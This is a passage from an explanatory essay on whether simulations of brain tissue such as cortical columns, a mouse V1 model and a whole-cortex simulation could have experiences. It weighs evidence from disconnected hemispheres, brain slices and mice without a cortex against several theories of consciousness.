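The missing changes in neuromodulator levels probably matter less for whether a simulation has any experience than for what that experience is like. A person sitting quietly does not lose consciousness between bursts of noradrenaline. Many simulations also cover a few seconds at most, and real levels might hardly change in that time. But a simulation with fixed neuromodulator settings lacks one of the ways a brain marks an event as important, which is relevant to whether anything could feel good or bad to it.

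### Experience with almost no input

In a vivid dream, the brain blocks most signals from the senses and most commands to the muscles. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) describes more extreme cases. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the body and the outside world thoroughly enough for surgery, yet some patients have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can leave a person completely paralysed and with little sensation. Doctors may find no reflexes and suspect brain death, but some patients later recall having been vividly conscious.

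A brain can therefore do without most of its sensory input, at least for a while. But these brains still had a brainstem and thalamus, and they had years of earlier input to draw on, as do the brains of people who go blind as adults. The simulations have no equivalent of those years, except for the training that some of them received. If a simulated V1 had experiences, they would probably lack the objects and scenes of a person's dreams.

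### Disconnected cortex in awake children

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by disconnecting a damaged hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the rest of the brain. After this operation, called hemispherotomy, the disconnected tissue stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply. The child wakes up and can talk and play using the other hemisphere, but there is no way to put questions to the disconnected tissue or get answers from it.

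Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared EEGs recorded in ten awake children before surgery and at least six months after it. They excluded stretches with epileptic activity and measured how quickly the power of the remaining signal falls as its frequency rises:

P(f) = c · f^β

Here P is the power at frequency f, c is a constant, and β, the spectral exponent, is normally negative. The signal has a tenth as much power at 10 cycles per second as at 1 if β is −1, and a thousandth as much if β is −3. A more negative β means slow activity dominates, as in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and the vegetative state.

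After surgery, β became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues found that the values there matched those of 44 children without neurological problems in the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep. In the connected hemisphere, β stayed in the waking range. Recordings made up to three years after surgery still showed slow waves, though these were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep.

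In the seven children who had a whole hemisphere disconnected, both hemispheres lost their connections with each other, but only the disconnected hemisphere developed the slow waves. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex, including the thalamus and the brainstem's arousal systems.

They conclude that the disconnected cortex probably has reduced awareness or none, but they are cautious. In one large survey, people in the deepest stage of sleep had some experience to report about 30 per cent of the time. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Wikler's dogs also suggest that slow waves don't always mean unconsciousness.

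Results from brain scans are more mixed. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) studied two children. According to a computer classifier, activity in the disconnected hemisphere resembled that of patients in a minimally conscious state. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) examined eight disconnected hemispheres and found that activity in some regions of the default-mode network still rose and fell together. This network is most active when people daydream or remember. Bauer and colleagues regard its activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The retained activity is weak evidence of experience, because similar networks can persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and even coma.

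Simulated cortex need not be in a similar sleep-like state. Most simulations have background drive, and Markram and colleagues found that their network could switch sharply from synchronous to asynchronous activity. A simulation tuned to resemble waking cortex may have no slow waves. The tuning might have restored whatever cortex needs for experience, or only removed the slow waves that indicate something is missing.

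### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues call a conscious system an "island of awareness" if sensory input cannot shape its experience and it cannot express itself through movement. Their candidates are disconnected hemispheres, brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, and whole brains kept alive outside the body. They point out that people can remain conscious after losing nearly all their input, or nearly all their output, as in locked-in syndrome. Most theories of consciousness also hold that experience depends directly only on what happens inside the brain. If so, complete isolation would not by itself rule out experience.

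Whether a disconnected hemisphere could be conscious depends largely on what the deeper parts of the brain contribute. Bayne and colleagues compare two possibilities. Activity in the brainstem and thalamus might simply cause the cortex to enter a conscious state, in which case electrical or chemical stimulation might be able to replace that activity. Alternatively, the activity might be part of what consciousness consists of, and then no amount of stimulation would make cortex conscious on its own.

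Background drive is a crude version of the stimulation that Bayne and colleagues imagine. A simulated column with suitable drive is therefore a possible candidate for experience if the deeper structures only cause experience, but a very poor one if they are part of what constitutes it. Their role might also differ from one structure to another. The brainstem's arousal systems might be replaceable while the parts of the thalamus that link distant areas of cortex are not. In that case, a missing thalamic loop would matter more than missing neuromodulators.

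Activity in these models depends heavily on external drive. Bayne and colleagues cite experiments on slabs of living cortex cut off from the rest of the brain. A slab 10 by 6 millimetres became active only about once every 10 to 30 seconds, while one 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves about once a second. The Allen Institute's V1 model is a cylinder only 1.7 millimetres across, and living cortex of that size would probably be silent most of the time without external drive.

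Some philosophers deny that islands of awareness can exist because they think experience consists partly of a continuing exchange with the body and the world. Dreams are hard to explain on this view, although a dreamer still has a body and usually wakes up.

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, object instead to how Bayne and colleagues propose to detect an island. One of the proposed tests sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measures how complex the response is. People score high when awake, dreaming or hallucinating under ketamine, and low in dreamless sleep. On an adapted version of the test, slices of cortex scored 0.2, which in a person would indicate unconsciousness. Cecconi and colleagues doubt that the score means the same thing in a slice. People know that a temperature of 40 °C is a fever in a woman but normal in a bird because they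 can tell in other ways whether a bird is ill, but they have no other way to tell whether an island is aware.

Bayne and colleagues replied that anyone who attributes consciousness to animals already has to extend measures from people to other creatures. They also argued that isolated brain tissue is made of neurons, so it does not raise the doubts that silicon-based AI systems do about whether other materials can support consciousness. The second argument does not apply to a simulation. A researcher could easily stimulate the V1 model and calculate a complexity score, but a high score would face both the objection from Cecconi and colleagues and the dispute over functionalism. The argument for islands of awareness makes experience without input or output a serious possibility, but it does not show that any particular piece of tissue has such experience, much less that a program does.

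### Feedback and the upper dendrites

Some of the best evidence about feedback comes from pyramidal cells in layer 5. The cell body lies deep in the cortex, but one long dendrite rises from it and branches out just below the surface. Sensory signals arrive mostly near the cell body, and feedback from higher areas mostly at the upper branches. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, explain how signals that arrive so far from the cell body can still affect its firing. Enough input to an upper branch produces a local electrical event there. Several of these together can set off a larger event, carried by calcium, which makes the cell body fire a burst of spikes.

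Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum tested this link in mice in a study published in 2020. They activated the upper branches directly with light from a tiny optical probe and recorded voltages at different depths. In awake mice, the cell bodies soon fired. Under each of three anaesthetics (isoflurane, urethane, and ketamine combined with xylazine), the signal faded on its way down and the cell bodies fired little or not at all. Sensory signals that arrive near the cell body can still make it fire under anaesthesia, so the drugs seem to block feedback selectively.

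Blocking muscarinic receptors, or certain glutamate receptors, disconnected the upper branches in the same way. So did silencing part of the thalamus, according to *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents*. Feedback, acetylcholine and the thalamus therefore all affect the same type of cell. A simulation that lacks all three may be missing several parts of one mechanism, so it would be wrong to count the three absences as independent reasons for doubt.

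Other experiments support the link with consciousness. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) found that different anaesthetics made layer 5 pyramidal cells, and no other type of cortical cell, fire in synchrony (*General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*). According to Suzuki and Aru, the change coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness. During some brain waves of natural sleep, the upper branches of layer 5 cells follow the rhythm but the cell bodies do not.

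This does not prove that disconnecting the dendrites causes unconsciousness, because anaesthetics do many other things to the brain. If blocking muscarinic receptors disconnects the dendrites, and disconnection ends experience, it is also hard to see why animals given atropine, which blocks these receptors, stay awake. Perhaps the drug leaves enough receptors working, or perhaps consciousness can survive a partial disconnection.

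Feedback also seems to affect what an animal or person perceives. *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception* (Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) built on the group's earlier finding that activity in the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells tracks the threshold at which a mouse detects a touch. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh showed in 2001 that a magnetic pulse to a visual area concerned with movement can make a person see a moving spot of light. A second pulse, to V1 a few hundredths of a second later, could stop the person from seeing it. One explanation is that the person sees the spot only if feedback reaches an undisturbed V1.

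The simulations differ in how they treat upper dendrites. The compartment models in the Allen Institute's V1 have passive dendrites, so feedback weakens on its way to the cell body and cannot set off a calcium event. In this one respect, they always slightly resemble cells under anaesthesia. Point neurons have no upper dendrites, and any feedback they receive acts directly on the voltage that makes them fire, so it cannot be disconnected from their firing. Blue Brain's cells have active dendrites, but most of their input from other regions is artificial.

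Whether point neurons lose anything important depends on why dendrites matter. If experience only requires feedback to influence a cell's output, a point neuron can meet that condition, but it cannot if the dendrite must combine signals in its own way. Wong Campos (2026) measured voltage in several dendritic branches at once in living animals and found that it mostly rose and fell together across the upper dendrites. This is consistent with dendrites and cell bodies being well connected during waking, and it makes the simplification to a point neuron look somewhat less drastic.

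The feedback has to carry information. Random spikes give V1 no information about how a higher area has interpreted an image. In the simulation of the whole mouse cortex, signals pass between areas in both directions, but there is little sensory input for them to process.

### Living brain slices

Living brain slices lack much of what the simulations lack, and some come from people. Surgeons treating epilepsy or cancer often remove a piece of cortex or hippocampus about the size of a sugar cube, which researchers cut into slices that can keep working for weeks (Farahany et al., 2018).

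Such a slice can have as many neurons as a large simulation. Human cortex has roughly 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a slice 10 millimetres wide, 3 millimetres deep and 0.35 millimetres thick contains about 300,000, compared with 231,000 in the V1 model. Its cells have all their ion channels, its surviving connections are those of a particular person, and its synapses can still change in lasting ways. The dispute over functionalism does not apply to the slice, because it is brain tissue.

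Even so, Farahany and Greely's group judged the chance of consciousness in such tissue "extremely remote", because it has no sensory input and cannot communicate with other brain regions. Rules for human tissue outside the body covered how researchers obtain, store, share and identify it, but did not limit what they do to it in experiments. Researchers destroy it afterwards like any other tissue. Welfare rules for rats generally cover the animal's life and death, but not what happens to a slice of its brain.

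Farahany and Greely's group wanted guidelines in place before brain models become more complex, and advised ethics boards to recruit experts on these models. They also asked whether a sufficiently advanced model might one day need something like a guardian to represent its interests.

Nobody protects slices, but that is not evidence that they feel nothing. Still, someone who worries about the 2015 Blue Brain model but accepts ordinary work on slices needs to explain the difference. The most plausible difference is background drive, since an ordinary slice is either quiet or produces slow waves, whereas a simulation can be made to fire as if awake. In the experiment behind the score of 0.2, published in 2018, Mattia D'Andola and colleagues also gave their slices drugs that act like neuromodulators. The slices became less prone to fall silent, and their responses became more complex. Few people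 would say that the drugs had created a welfare subject, and a simulated cortical column with suitable drive seems no better a candidate than a slice treated this way.

The simulation of the whole mouse cortex is closer to a disconnected hemisphere with artificial stimulation, so the comparison does not cover it. The hemisphere is the stronger candidate for consciousness because it once belonged to a conscious person.

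### Which omissions matter

The lack of a thalamic loop lowers the probability of experience more clearly than any other omission in the cortical models. Hemispheres disconnected from deeper brain structures fall into a sleep-like state, and electrical stimulation of the central thalamus has partly restored consciousness in anaesthetised monkeys. Missing feedback also lowers the probability, especially for a model of a single area such as V1, but this effect overlaps with that of the missing thalamic loop because the thalamus helps control how feedback acts. Missing neuromodulators lower the probability only to the extent that the model also lacks their steady effects.

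A more basic reason for doubt is that consciousness may not depend on the cortex. Suzuki and Aru acknowledge that rats and cats without a cortex behave much like intact ones, and that people stay conscious after surgeons remove large parts of theirs. Some researchers conclude that the brainstem alone can support a simple kind of consciousness. If they are right, and the brainstem is also the only source of consciousness, simulations of cortex alone leave that source out.

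The lack of sensory input and of event-driven changes in neuromodulators mainly affects what an experience could be about. The same is probably true of the lack of a body. People with Guillain–Barré syndrome can lose most of their contact with their bodies and remain conscious, though all of them have had bodies since birth.

A lack of plasticity is weak evidence against a simulation having experiences at a given moment, because patients with amnesia still have them. Local recurrence is also weak evidence that a simulation has experiences, because cortex keeps its local connections in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in a dish. For a simulated retina, the missing feedback and thalamic loop are uninformative, because a living retina gets hardly any feedback and has no thalamic loop.

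## What theories of consciousness say about each simulation

Comparisons with living tissue are of limited use, because a slice or a disconnected hemisphere cannot report what it experiences, if anything. Theories of consciousness offer another approach, since each gives a condition for experience that researchers can check a simulation against. But most theories come from studies of people and animals with whole brains, so it is often unclear how much of the rest of the brain the theorists took for granted.

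### Recurrent processing theory

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory comes closest to counting the existing cortical models as conscious. In roughly the first tenth of a second after an image appears, signals sweep forward from V1 to higher areas, sometimes far enough to trigger a movement. Lamme holds that none of this is conscious, and that experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and neurons within each area influence one another, so that activity circulates.

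Many researchers think the activity must also spread across much of the brain. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The unproductive search for simple solutions to consciousness* (2020), Lamme saw no reason for this and argued that local recurrence in the sensory areas should be enough. On his view, a person might see something without being able to say so, because the activity never reached the areas that control speech.

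Lamme also wants neuroscientists to stop defining consciousness by introspection and report, as SelfAwarePatterns' *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* (2020) explains. If experience simply is recurrent processing, they can detect it by looking for recurrent processing. This makes the theory unusually easy to apply to a simulation, which cannot report anything but whose connections and activity are all recorded.

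If any recurrence is enough for consciousness, all the cortical models qualify, as do the CA1 models and the retina simulations with feedback from amacrine or horizontal cells. Retina models that only apply filters to a film do not qualify.

This reading of recurrence is far too broad. Any simulation that follows the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) feeds its state back into itself, including a weather model. Even a single leaky integrate-and-fire cell has a loop of sorts, since its next voltage depends on its present one. The theory needs a narrower definition of recurrence to distinguish minds from weather models.

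### What Lamme requires beyond loops

Lamme's experiments suggest what the narrower idea might be. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues showed monkeys a screen full of short slanted lines, with a square in which the lines slanted the other way. At first, each cell in V1 responded only to the lines in its own small patch of the image. From about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, cells whose patch lay inside the square fired more than cells whose patch lay outside it, even when the lines in the two patches were identical. This extra firing disappeared under anaesthesia, although the early response remained. The extra firing was also missing when an awake monkey failed to notice the square.

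A cell's own patch of the scene does not contain enough information to distinguish the square from the background, so the extra firing must depend on signals from elsewhere. Lamme thinks feedback from higher areas supplies much of this information. The recurrence he has in mind therefore organises a scene into objects and background, and it normally links areas that analyse the scene at different levels.

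He has also suggested that recurrence matters because it keeps connected cells active together long enough to open NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor that helps start lasting changes in synapses. It is unclear whether he would deny experience to a network that met his other conditions but had fixed synapses. If he would, his theory rules out experience in nearly all the simulations.

The V1 model comes closest to organising a scene, because it receives images and its cells influence one another across the cylinder. A modeller could show it Lamme's slanted lines and check for the extra firing. But its only feedback, in the version that has any, is the recording from area LM. In the whole-cortex simulation, areas do signal to each other in both directions, but there is almost no scene to organise.

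Blue Brain's column receives only artificial input in place of signals from touch and higher cortical areas. Its synapses include NMDA receptors, but in most runs their opening causes no lasting change. Lamme's recurrent processing theory is about perception, so it has little bearing on hippocampal area CA1. Under the theory, a retina's output is part of the feedforward sweep, even though the retina contains internal loops.

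No existing simulation meets all of Lamme's conditions, but the gap is not very large. A simulation that combined the V1 model's visual input with two-way signaling across the whole cortex, and passed the slanted-lines test, would meet most of them on a fair reading of the theory.

The theory itself is open to question. The monkeys' eye movements showed whether they had noticed the square, which is a kind of report. SelfAwarePatterns' *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020) points out that even experiments designed to avoid reports rely on activity that earlier experiments had linked to reports. Lamme therefore needs reports to connect recurrence with experience, but then asks researchers to trust that connection where no report is possible. This may be reasonable for a person whose attention is elsewhere, but it is much harder to justify for a block of cortex that has never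 been part of a person or animal.

### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) raised a more general problem in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. For each of several theories, they described a tiny network that meets that theory's criterion for consciousness but that hardly anyone would call conscious.

| Supposed mark of consciousness | Neurons needed |
|---|---|
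| Recurrence | 2 that excite each other |
| Synchronised firing | 3 |
| Competition between cells, stabilised by feedback to their inputs | 7 |
| A loop between perception and action | 2, as in a thermostat |
| Weakly linked clusters with a rich repertoire of states | 9 |

The last network is a response to an early measure of complexity that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. It has three groups of three neurons, with weak links between the groups. Each neuron can be in any of 2^p states, described by p binary digits, so p = 10 gives 1,024 possible states. The three neurons in a group settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in the next 50, the third in the next 25, and so on. They therefore agree on all p digits in under 200 milliseconds, however large p is.

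Either these networks are conscious, or the theories have left something out. Herzog and colleagues think the theories have left something out, but none of the obvious candidates seems to be what's missing. Size doesn't seem to be, because if each neuron in a chain is connected only to its neighbours, ten billion of them seem no more likely to be conscious than three. Attention doesn't seem to be, because a modeller can imitate it by adding an input from a second small group of cells. Nor does cognition, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 faster than most people, presumably without experiencing anything.

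Lamme accepts that tiny recurrent networks have some consciousness, though almost none. Herzog and colleagues reply that this makes it hard to count minds. If two three-neuron networks each have a little consciousness and someone connects them, the result could be one mind, the same two, or a new one for every loop. The V1 model contains a vast number of loops, and Lamme's answer does not settle whether they would produce one faint experience of a grating or many experiences too slight to matter.

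Defenders of the theories can also say that they never meant to list everything consciousness requires. Turning a key starts a car only if the car has fuel and a charged battery. Similarly, recurrence may make the difference between seeing and not seeing only in a brain that is already awake, with its brainstem, thalamus and body in place. Herzog and colleagues say something similar when they call conditions like recurrence necessary parts of a larger set that is sufficient. This is probably the best reply, but anyone who gives it can no longer use the theory to show that an isolated cortical column is conscious, because the column lacks most of what the theory takes for granted.

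The argument rests on an intuition about tiny networks, and intuitions about unfamiliar systems can be wrong. It also doesn't show that a column of 31,000 cells is no better a candidate for consciousness than a pair of cells. But the pair has recurrence too, so someone who thinks the column is conscious because it has recurrence needs to identify some other property that the pair lacks.

Newer theories face the same complaint. In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) made the small network argument one of several tests that any theory should pass. Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel have since made a proposal based partly on how the brain separates real perceptions from imagined ones. In a recent commentary, *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig argue that this proposal relies on functions that a system could perform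 without consciousness.

### Global workspace and higher-order theories

Global workspace theory requires much more than loops for consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how the brain might implement it. According to the theory, the brain's many specialised systems, such as those for vision, memory, speech and planning, compete for a workspace that can hold very little at once. Whatever enters the workspace is broadcast to all of them, and only broadcast information is conscious. Dehaene's experiments suggest that the brain activity caused by a faint image either fades within a few tenths of a second or suddenly becomes widespread and self-sustaining, which he calls ignition.

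The simulations of the column, V1, the retina and CA1 each cover one specialised system or part of one, so they contain no other systems to broadcast to. Training the V1 model on visual tasks did not change this, because a program outside the model counted the spikes in each answer group. Blue Brain's later, much larger model also covers only the part of the cortex that handles touch.

The whole-cortex simulation is harder to assess. It has the frontal and parietal areas that Dehaene regards as the core of the workspace, with long-range connections between them. But no experience or training has given its areas any skills, so a region that would help a mouse to plan can't do so in the simulation. Researchers could briefly stimulate the simulated V1 and see whether the activity fades or ignites, meaning that it spreads and sustains itself. Ignition alone would prove little, because epileptic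 seizures also do this.

Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states. On David Rosenthal's version, a person sees red consciously only if they have a suitable thought that they are seeing red. Hakwan Lau's less intellectual version requires a mechanism that classifies activity in the sensory areas as reflecting the outside world or as noise.

None of the simulations has the mechanism that higher-order theories require, one that represents the system's own mental states. Chen and colleagues trained a program to read the V1 model's cells, but the program was outside the network and its answers were about the images. The whole-cortex simulation includes areas that may contain the mechanism in mammals, but they have not been trained to represent the simulation's own states. A critic could build a tiny network in which one neuron fires when another does, and call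 it higher-order. Rosenthal could reply that responding to a cell is not the same as representing it as seeing something. He would then need to explain what representing requires, but the existing simulations fall too far short for the details to matter.

### Dendritic integration theory

Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed dendritic integration theory in 2020, partly to explain the finding that anaesthetics disconnect the upper dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells from their cell bodies. According to the theory, a person is conscious only while signals at the two ends of these cells can combine. Loops through the thalamus help keep the ends coupled. For consciousness, the cells must also take part in an exchange of signals across the cortex.

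This theory depends more than any other on detail within the cell. The compartment models in the Allen Institute's V1 don't meet its requirements because their dendrites are passive. The whole-cortex neurons probably don't either, because their active channels are at or near the cell body. A point neuron could meet them only on a loose reading, in which feedback just has to influence the cell's firing.

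Blue Brain's layer 5 cells have active dendrites that can produce the calcium events the theory relies on, so they meet its cellular condition. The column still lacks a thalamic loop and real signals from other areas. CA1 also has pyramidal cells with active dendrites, but it has no layer 5, and the 2024 model leaves out the perforant path, which connects to the outermost branches of those dendrites. The retina has no equivalent cells.

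The ranking is therefore almost the reverse of a ranking by size. For example, a simulated column of 31,000 cells ranks above a simulated cortex of nine million.

### Integrated information and the computer's hardware

Integrated information theory, which Tononi developed, starts from experience and works back to physics. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch list five features they take every experience to have. For example, an experience is unified, so a person sees a red triangle, not a colourless triangle and a separate patch of red. They infer that a conscious system must also be unified, meaning that any cut through it would change its causal powers. Φ measures how much the system loses from the least damaging cut. If overlapping systems have some Φ, only the one with the most is conscious.

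A simplified calculation gives the idea. Take two units, A and B, each of which copies the other's state at every step. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on. Now cut the connection from A to B and let B receive random noise instead. B has only an even chance of being on, so the probability of the next state falls from 1 to ½. The loss, in bits, is

log₂(p_intact / p_cut) = log₂(1 / ½) = 1

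Cutting the connection from B to A causes the same loss, so neither connection can be cut without a loss. If B copied A but A ignored B, cutting the connection from B to A would change nothing, and the loss would be log₂(1/1) = 0. The theory therefore requires feedback loops, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains. The full calculation includes causes as well as effects, and every combination of units.

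When an ordinary computer simulates A and B, it stores their states in two memory cells. To swap them, a processor copies the first cell's value into a temporary store, moves the second cell's value into the first, and then writes the stored value into the second. On most ticks of the computer's clock, each cell keeps its value whatever the other contains. The physical cells therefore do not form a loop as the simulated units do, and a cut between them loses log₂(1/1) = 0 bits.

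The theory applies to the physical parts, because only they have causal powers of their own. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the full analysis to a basic computer that perfectly simulates another system of on–off units. They found that the two could do the same things without having the same experience, no matter what function the simulated system performs. They think this may hold even for a computer that simulates every neuron in a human brain.

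A processor contains loops, so its Φ need not be exactly zero everywhere, but each transistor depends directly on only a few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that the machine would probably break down into many small parts with hardly any causal structure, regardless of its software. On this theory, any experience Fugaku has would be much the same whether it is simulating a mouse's cortex or forecasting the weather.

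One might object that the two memory cells do swap values when observed only once every few ticks. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) raises a version of this puzzle, since the theory requires researchers to consider every possible level of description and choose the one with the most Φ. Defenders can answer that the cells swap values only because the processor is running a particular program, and that under another program they would no longer affect each other. On this view, the power to swap the values belongs to the processor and its stored instructions, which have to count as part of the system.

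The theory implies the same conclusion about all five simulations, and adding ion channels or neuromodulators would not change it, though using different hardware might. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) notes that, under the theory, a neuromorphic computer could be conscious if its parts physically influence one another as neurons do. A version of the V1 model built as a circuit, with a separate device for each cell and a wire for each connection, would therefore need a new assessment.

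Tononi and Koch think the retina stays outside the main conscious system in an intact brain, but their theory does not rule out that an isolated retina forms a small one of its own. They also think a nearly silent cortex could be conscious, because a neuron that could have fired but did not still affects what happens next. A quiet slice of living cortex might therefore have more experience than a simulation with realistic firing.

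### The functionalist reply

Computational functionalists deny that the layout of the hardware matters in this way. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan imagines someone's neurons being gradually replaced by digital equivalents. The person would behave normally throughout and still say that they could see and feel. If a digital brain has no experience, the person's experience must have faded or vanished along the way without changing what they said. Tononi could accept this, since he thinks the same behaviour can occur with or without experience. He could also say that experience would survive as long as the new devices were wired to one another like the old neurons, and would disappear only when one processor took over the work of many.

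Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that no experiment could show Tononi to be right. A recurrent network whose state follows the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) reaches, after three steps, the state

x(3) = f(I(2), f(I(1), f(I(0), x(0))))

A loop that applies a function f three times gives the same result as a chain of three copies of f. In the same way, engineers can unfold a recurrent network, for any limited period, into a larger one in which signals only move forward. The two networks will give identical answers to every question about what they experience, yet integrated information theory counts only the recurrent one as conscious. Lamme's theory does too, if it is about physical loops. Defenders reply that scientists can establish what matters in human brains, which are not unfolded, and then apply it elsewhere. This is a fair reply, although applying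 those findings to a supercomputer takes a good deal of trust.

Functionalists can hold that consciousness depends on more than a system's inputs and outputs. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree that a giant lookup table might give all the right answers and still lack whatever consciousness requires. They distinguish a system that an observer merely interprets as a brain from one that has the relevant organisation itself. In the second kind of system, the states that correspond to the brain's states must affect what the machine does next, which one can test by interfering with those states.

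The V1 program would pass a simple version of this check, because raising one cell's stored voltage until it spikes changes the voltages the program computes for the cells downstream. Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies that such a program is conscious must say which part of the relevant organisation it lacks. Tononi can say that it lacks direct physical influence between the units. The two sides can therefore agree about what the computer does but disagree about whether consciousness requires that kind of influence.

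*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment that suggests why the causes of spikes might matter. Scientists record every spike in someone's brain during an experience, and later force each neuron to fire at exactly the same times. If the experience returns, the connections between the neurons seem irrelevant, since cutting them would not change any of the spikes. If it does not return, the pattern of spikes is not enough to produce the experience. A simulation computes each cell's spikes from the activity of other cells, so it is a better candidate for consciousness than a playback or a recording, such as the saved output of a run.

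Experts disagree widely about whether and when AI could be conscious. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. This dispute matters less for existing brain simulations than for a faithful simulation of a whole brain, where it would be decisive. Kanai and Ma do not claim that present digital systems have the organisation needed for consciousness, and a functionalist can doubt that a column of cortex has it even in an animal.

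### Living bodies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects functionalism for a different reason. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thinks the brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, including its temperature, heartbeat and energy supply, and that experience arises from this process. Brains, unlike computers, also have no clean division between software and hardware, since a neuron keeps itself alive at the same time as it fires.

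The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that this view has many possible versions. If consciousness requires life itself, no program will ever be conscious. If it requires regulating a body that can fail, a program might one day do this for a simulated body, although a strict reader of Seth would say that the simulated body is not at risk of anything. The existing simulations have neither a metabolism nor a body, so they don't qualify as conscious under either version.

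Seth's view also reverses the usual order of concern about simulations and tissue. It gives more reason for concern about a slice of human cortex in a dish than about a perfect simulation of that slice, because only the slice is alive.

### Mice without a cortex

Björn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms have each argued that the most basic kind of experience comes from structures below the cortex. Merker thinks the upper brainstem combines information about an animal's surroundings, body and needs, and uses it to choose what to do next. He supported this in 2007 with descriptions of children born with almost no cortex who smile, cry and seem to know familiar people. None of the five simulations contains these structures. CerebroSim has a generic brainstem, but it is too crude to do what Merker describes.

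Two groups have recently studied mice in a similar condition. In September 2026, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford published work on mice engineered to lack nearly all their cerebral cortex, to make room for growing human brain tissue (The Transmitter, *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex*, 2026). Most of the hippocampus was missing too (Move the Needle, *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue*, 2026).

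Even without the human tissue, the mice moved well. Pașca said in NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) that nobody watching them could tell that half their brain volume was missing. But they had trouble with memory tasks, and closer testing also showed problems with fine coordination.

In *Life without Cortex*, Zheng, Turan and colleagues at Caltech (2024) tested a different strain of mice, born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex. These mice escaped from predators, hunted prey, found their way through a complex labyrinth and remembered for weeks what they had learned. They took about three times as long as normal mice to master a task, mainly because they explored less and repeated themselves more. They learned where a reward was in the maze after a single visit to it. They were clumsy with their front toes and did not take shelter after fleeing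 a threat.

People can do surprisingly complicated things without being aware of them, as blindsight suggests, and perhaps a mouse without a cortex hunts in the same way. If so, its hunting does not show that it is conscious, or that consciousness comes from somewhere other than the cortex. This will be hard to accept for someone who thinks normal mice are conscious because of how they behave, since the behaviour is so similar, but not for someone who thinks so because normal mice have a cortex.

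Both strains also keep some cortex. The animals grew up without the rest, so other parts of their brains may have taken over jobs the cortex does in other mice. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rodents use the cortex and hippocampus very differently from primates, which makes it risky to generalise to people.

If mice without a cortex are conscious, then a cortex isn't necessary for experience, but it might still be sufficient. To rule out experience in the cortical simulations, Merker's supporters need the stronger claim that a cortex alone can't produce experience, and the mice provide no evidence about that. The mice do show that much of what makes a mouse seem to have a mind can survive without the part of the brain that the Allen Institute simulated on Fugaku.

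The researchers' precautions reflect the more common view. They placed about 4 million human neurons in the mice and stopped the experiments when the neurons were about six months old, before the cells could form a connection that some researchers consider a hallmark of consciousness. Nita Farahany, who advised the project on ethics, told NPR that the aim was to stop before consciousness might emerge. On Merker's view, the mice would have been conscious before they received any human cells.

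The human tissue was not yet working cortex. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer said that the tissue's connections to the mouse brain were well documented but that nobody had yet shown it to be functionally integrated. He also said that its activity resembled that of developing tissue.

### The indicator method

One option is to use several theories at once. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues listed 14 indicator properties for assessing AI systems. They left out integrated information theory because they took computational functionalism as a working assumption. Two of the properties come from recurrent processing theory, four from global workspace theory and four from higher-order theories. The others concern predictive processing, a model of one's own attention, agency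 and embodiment. The more of these properties a system has, the stronger a candidate for consciousness it is. The group, with new members including Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, updated the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026).

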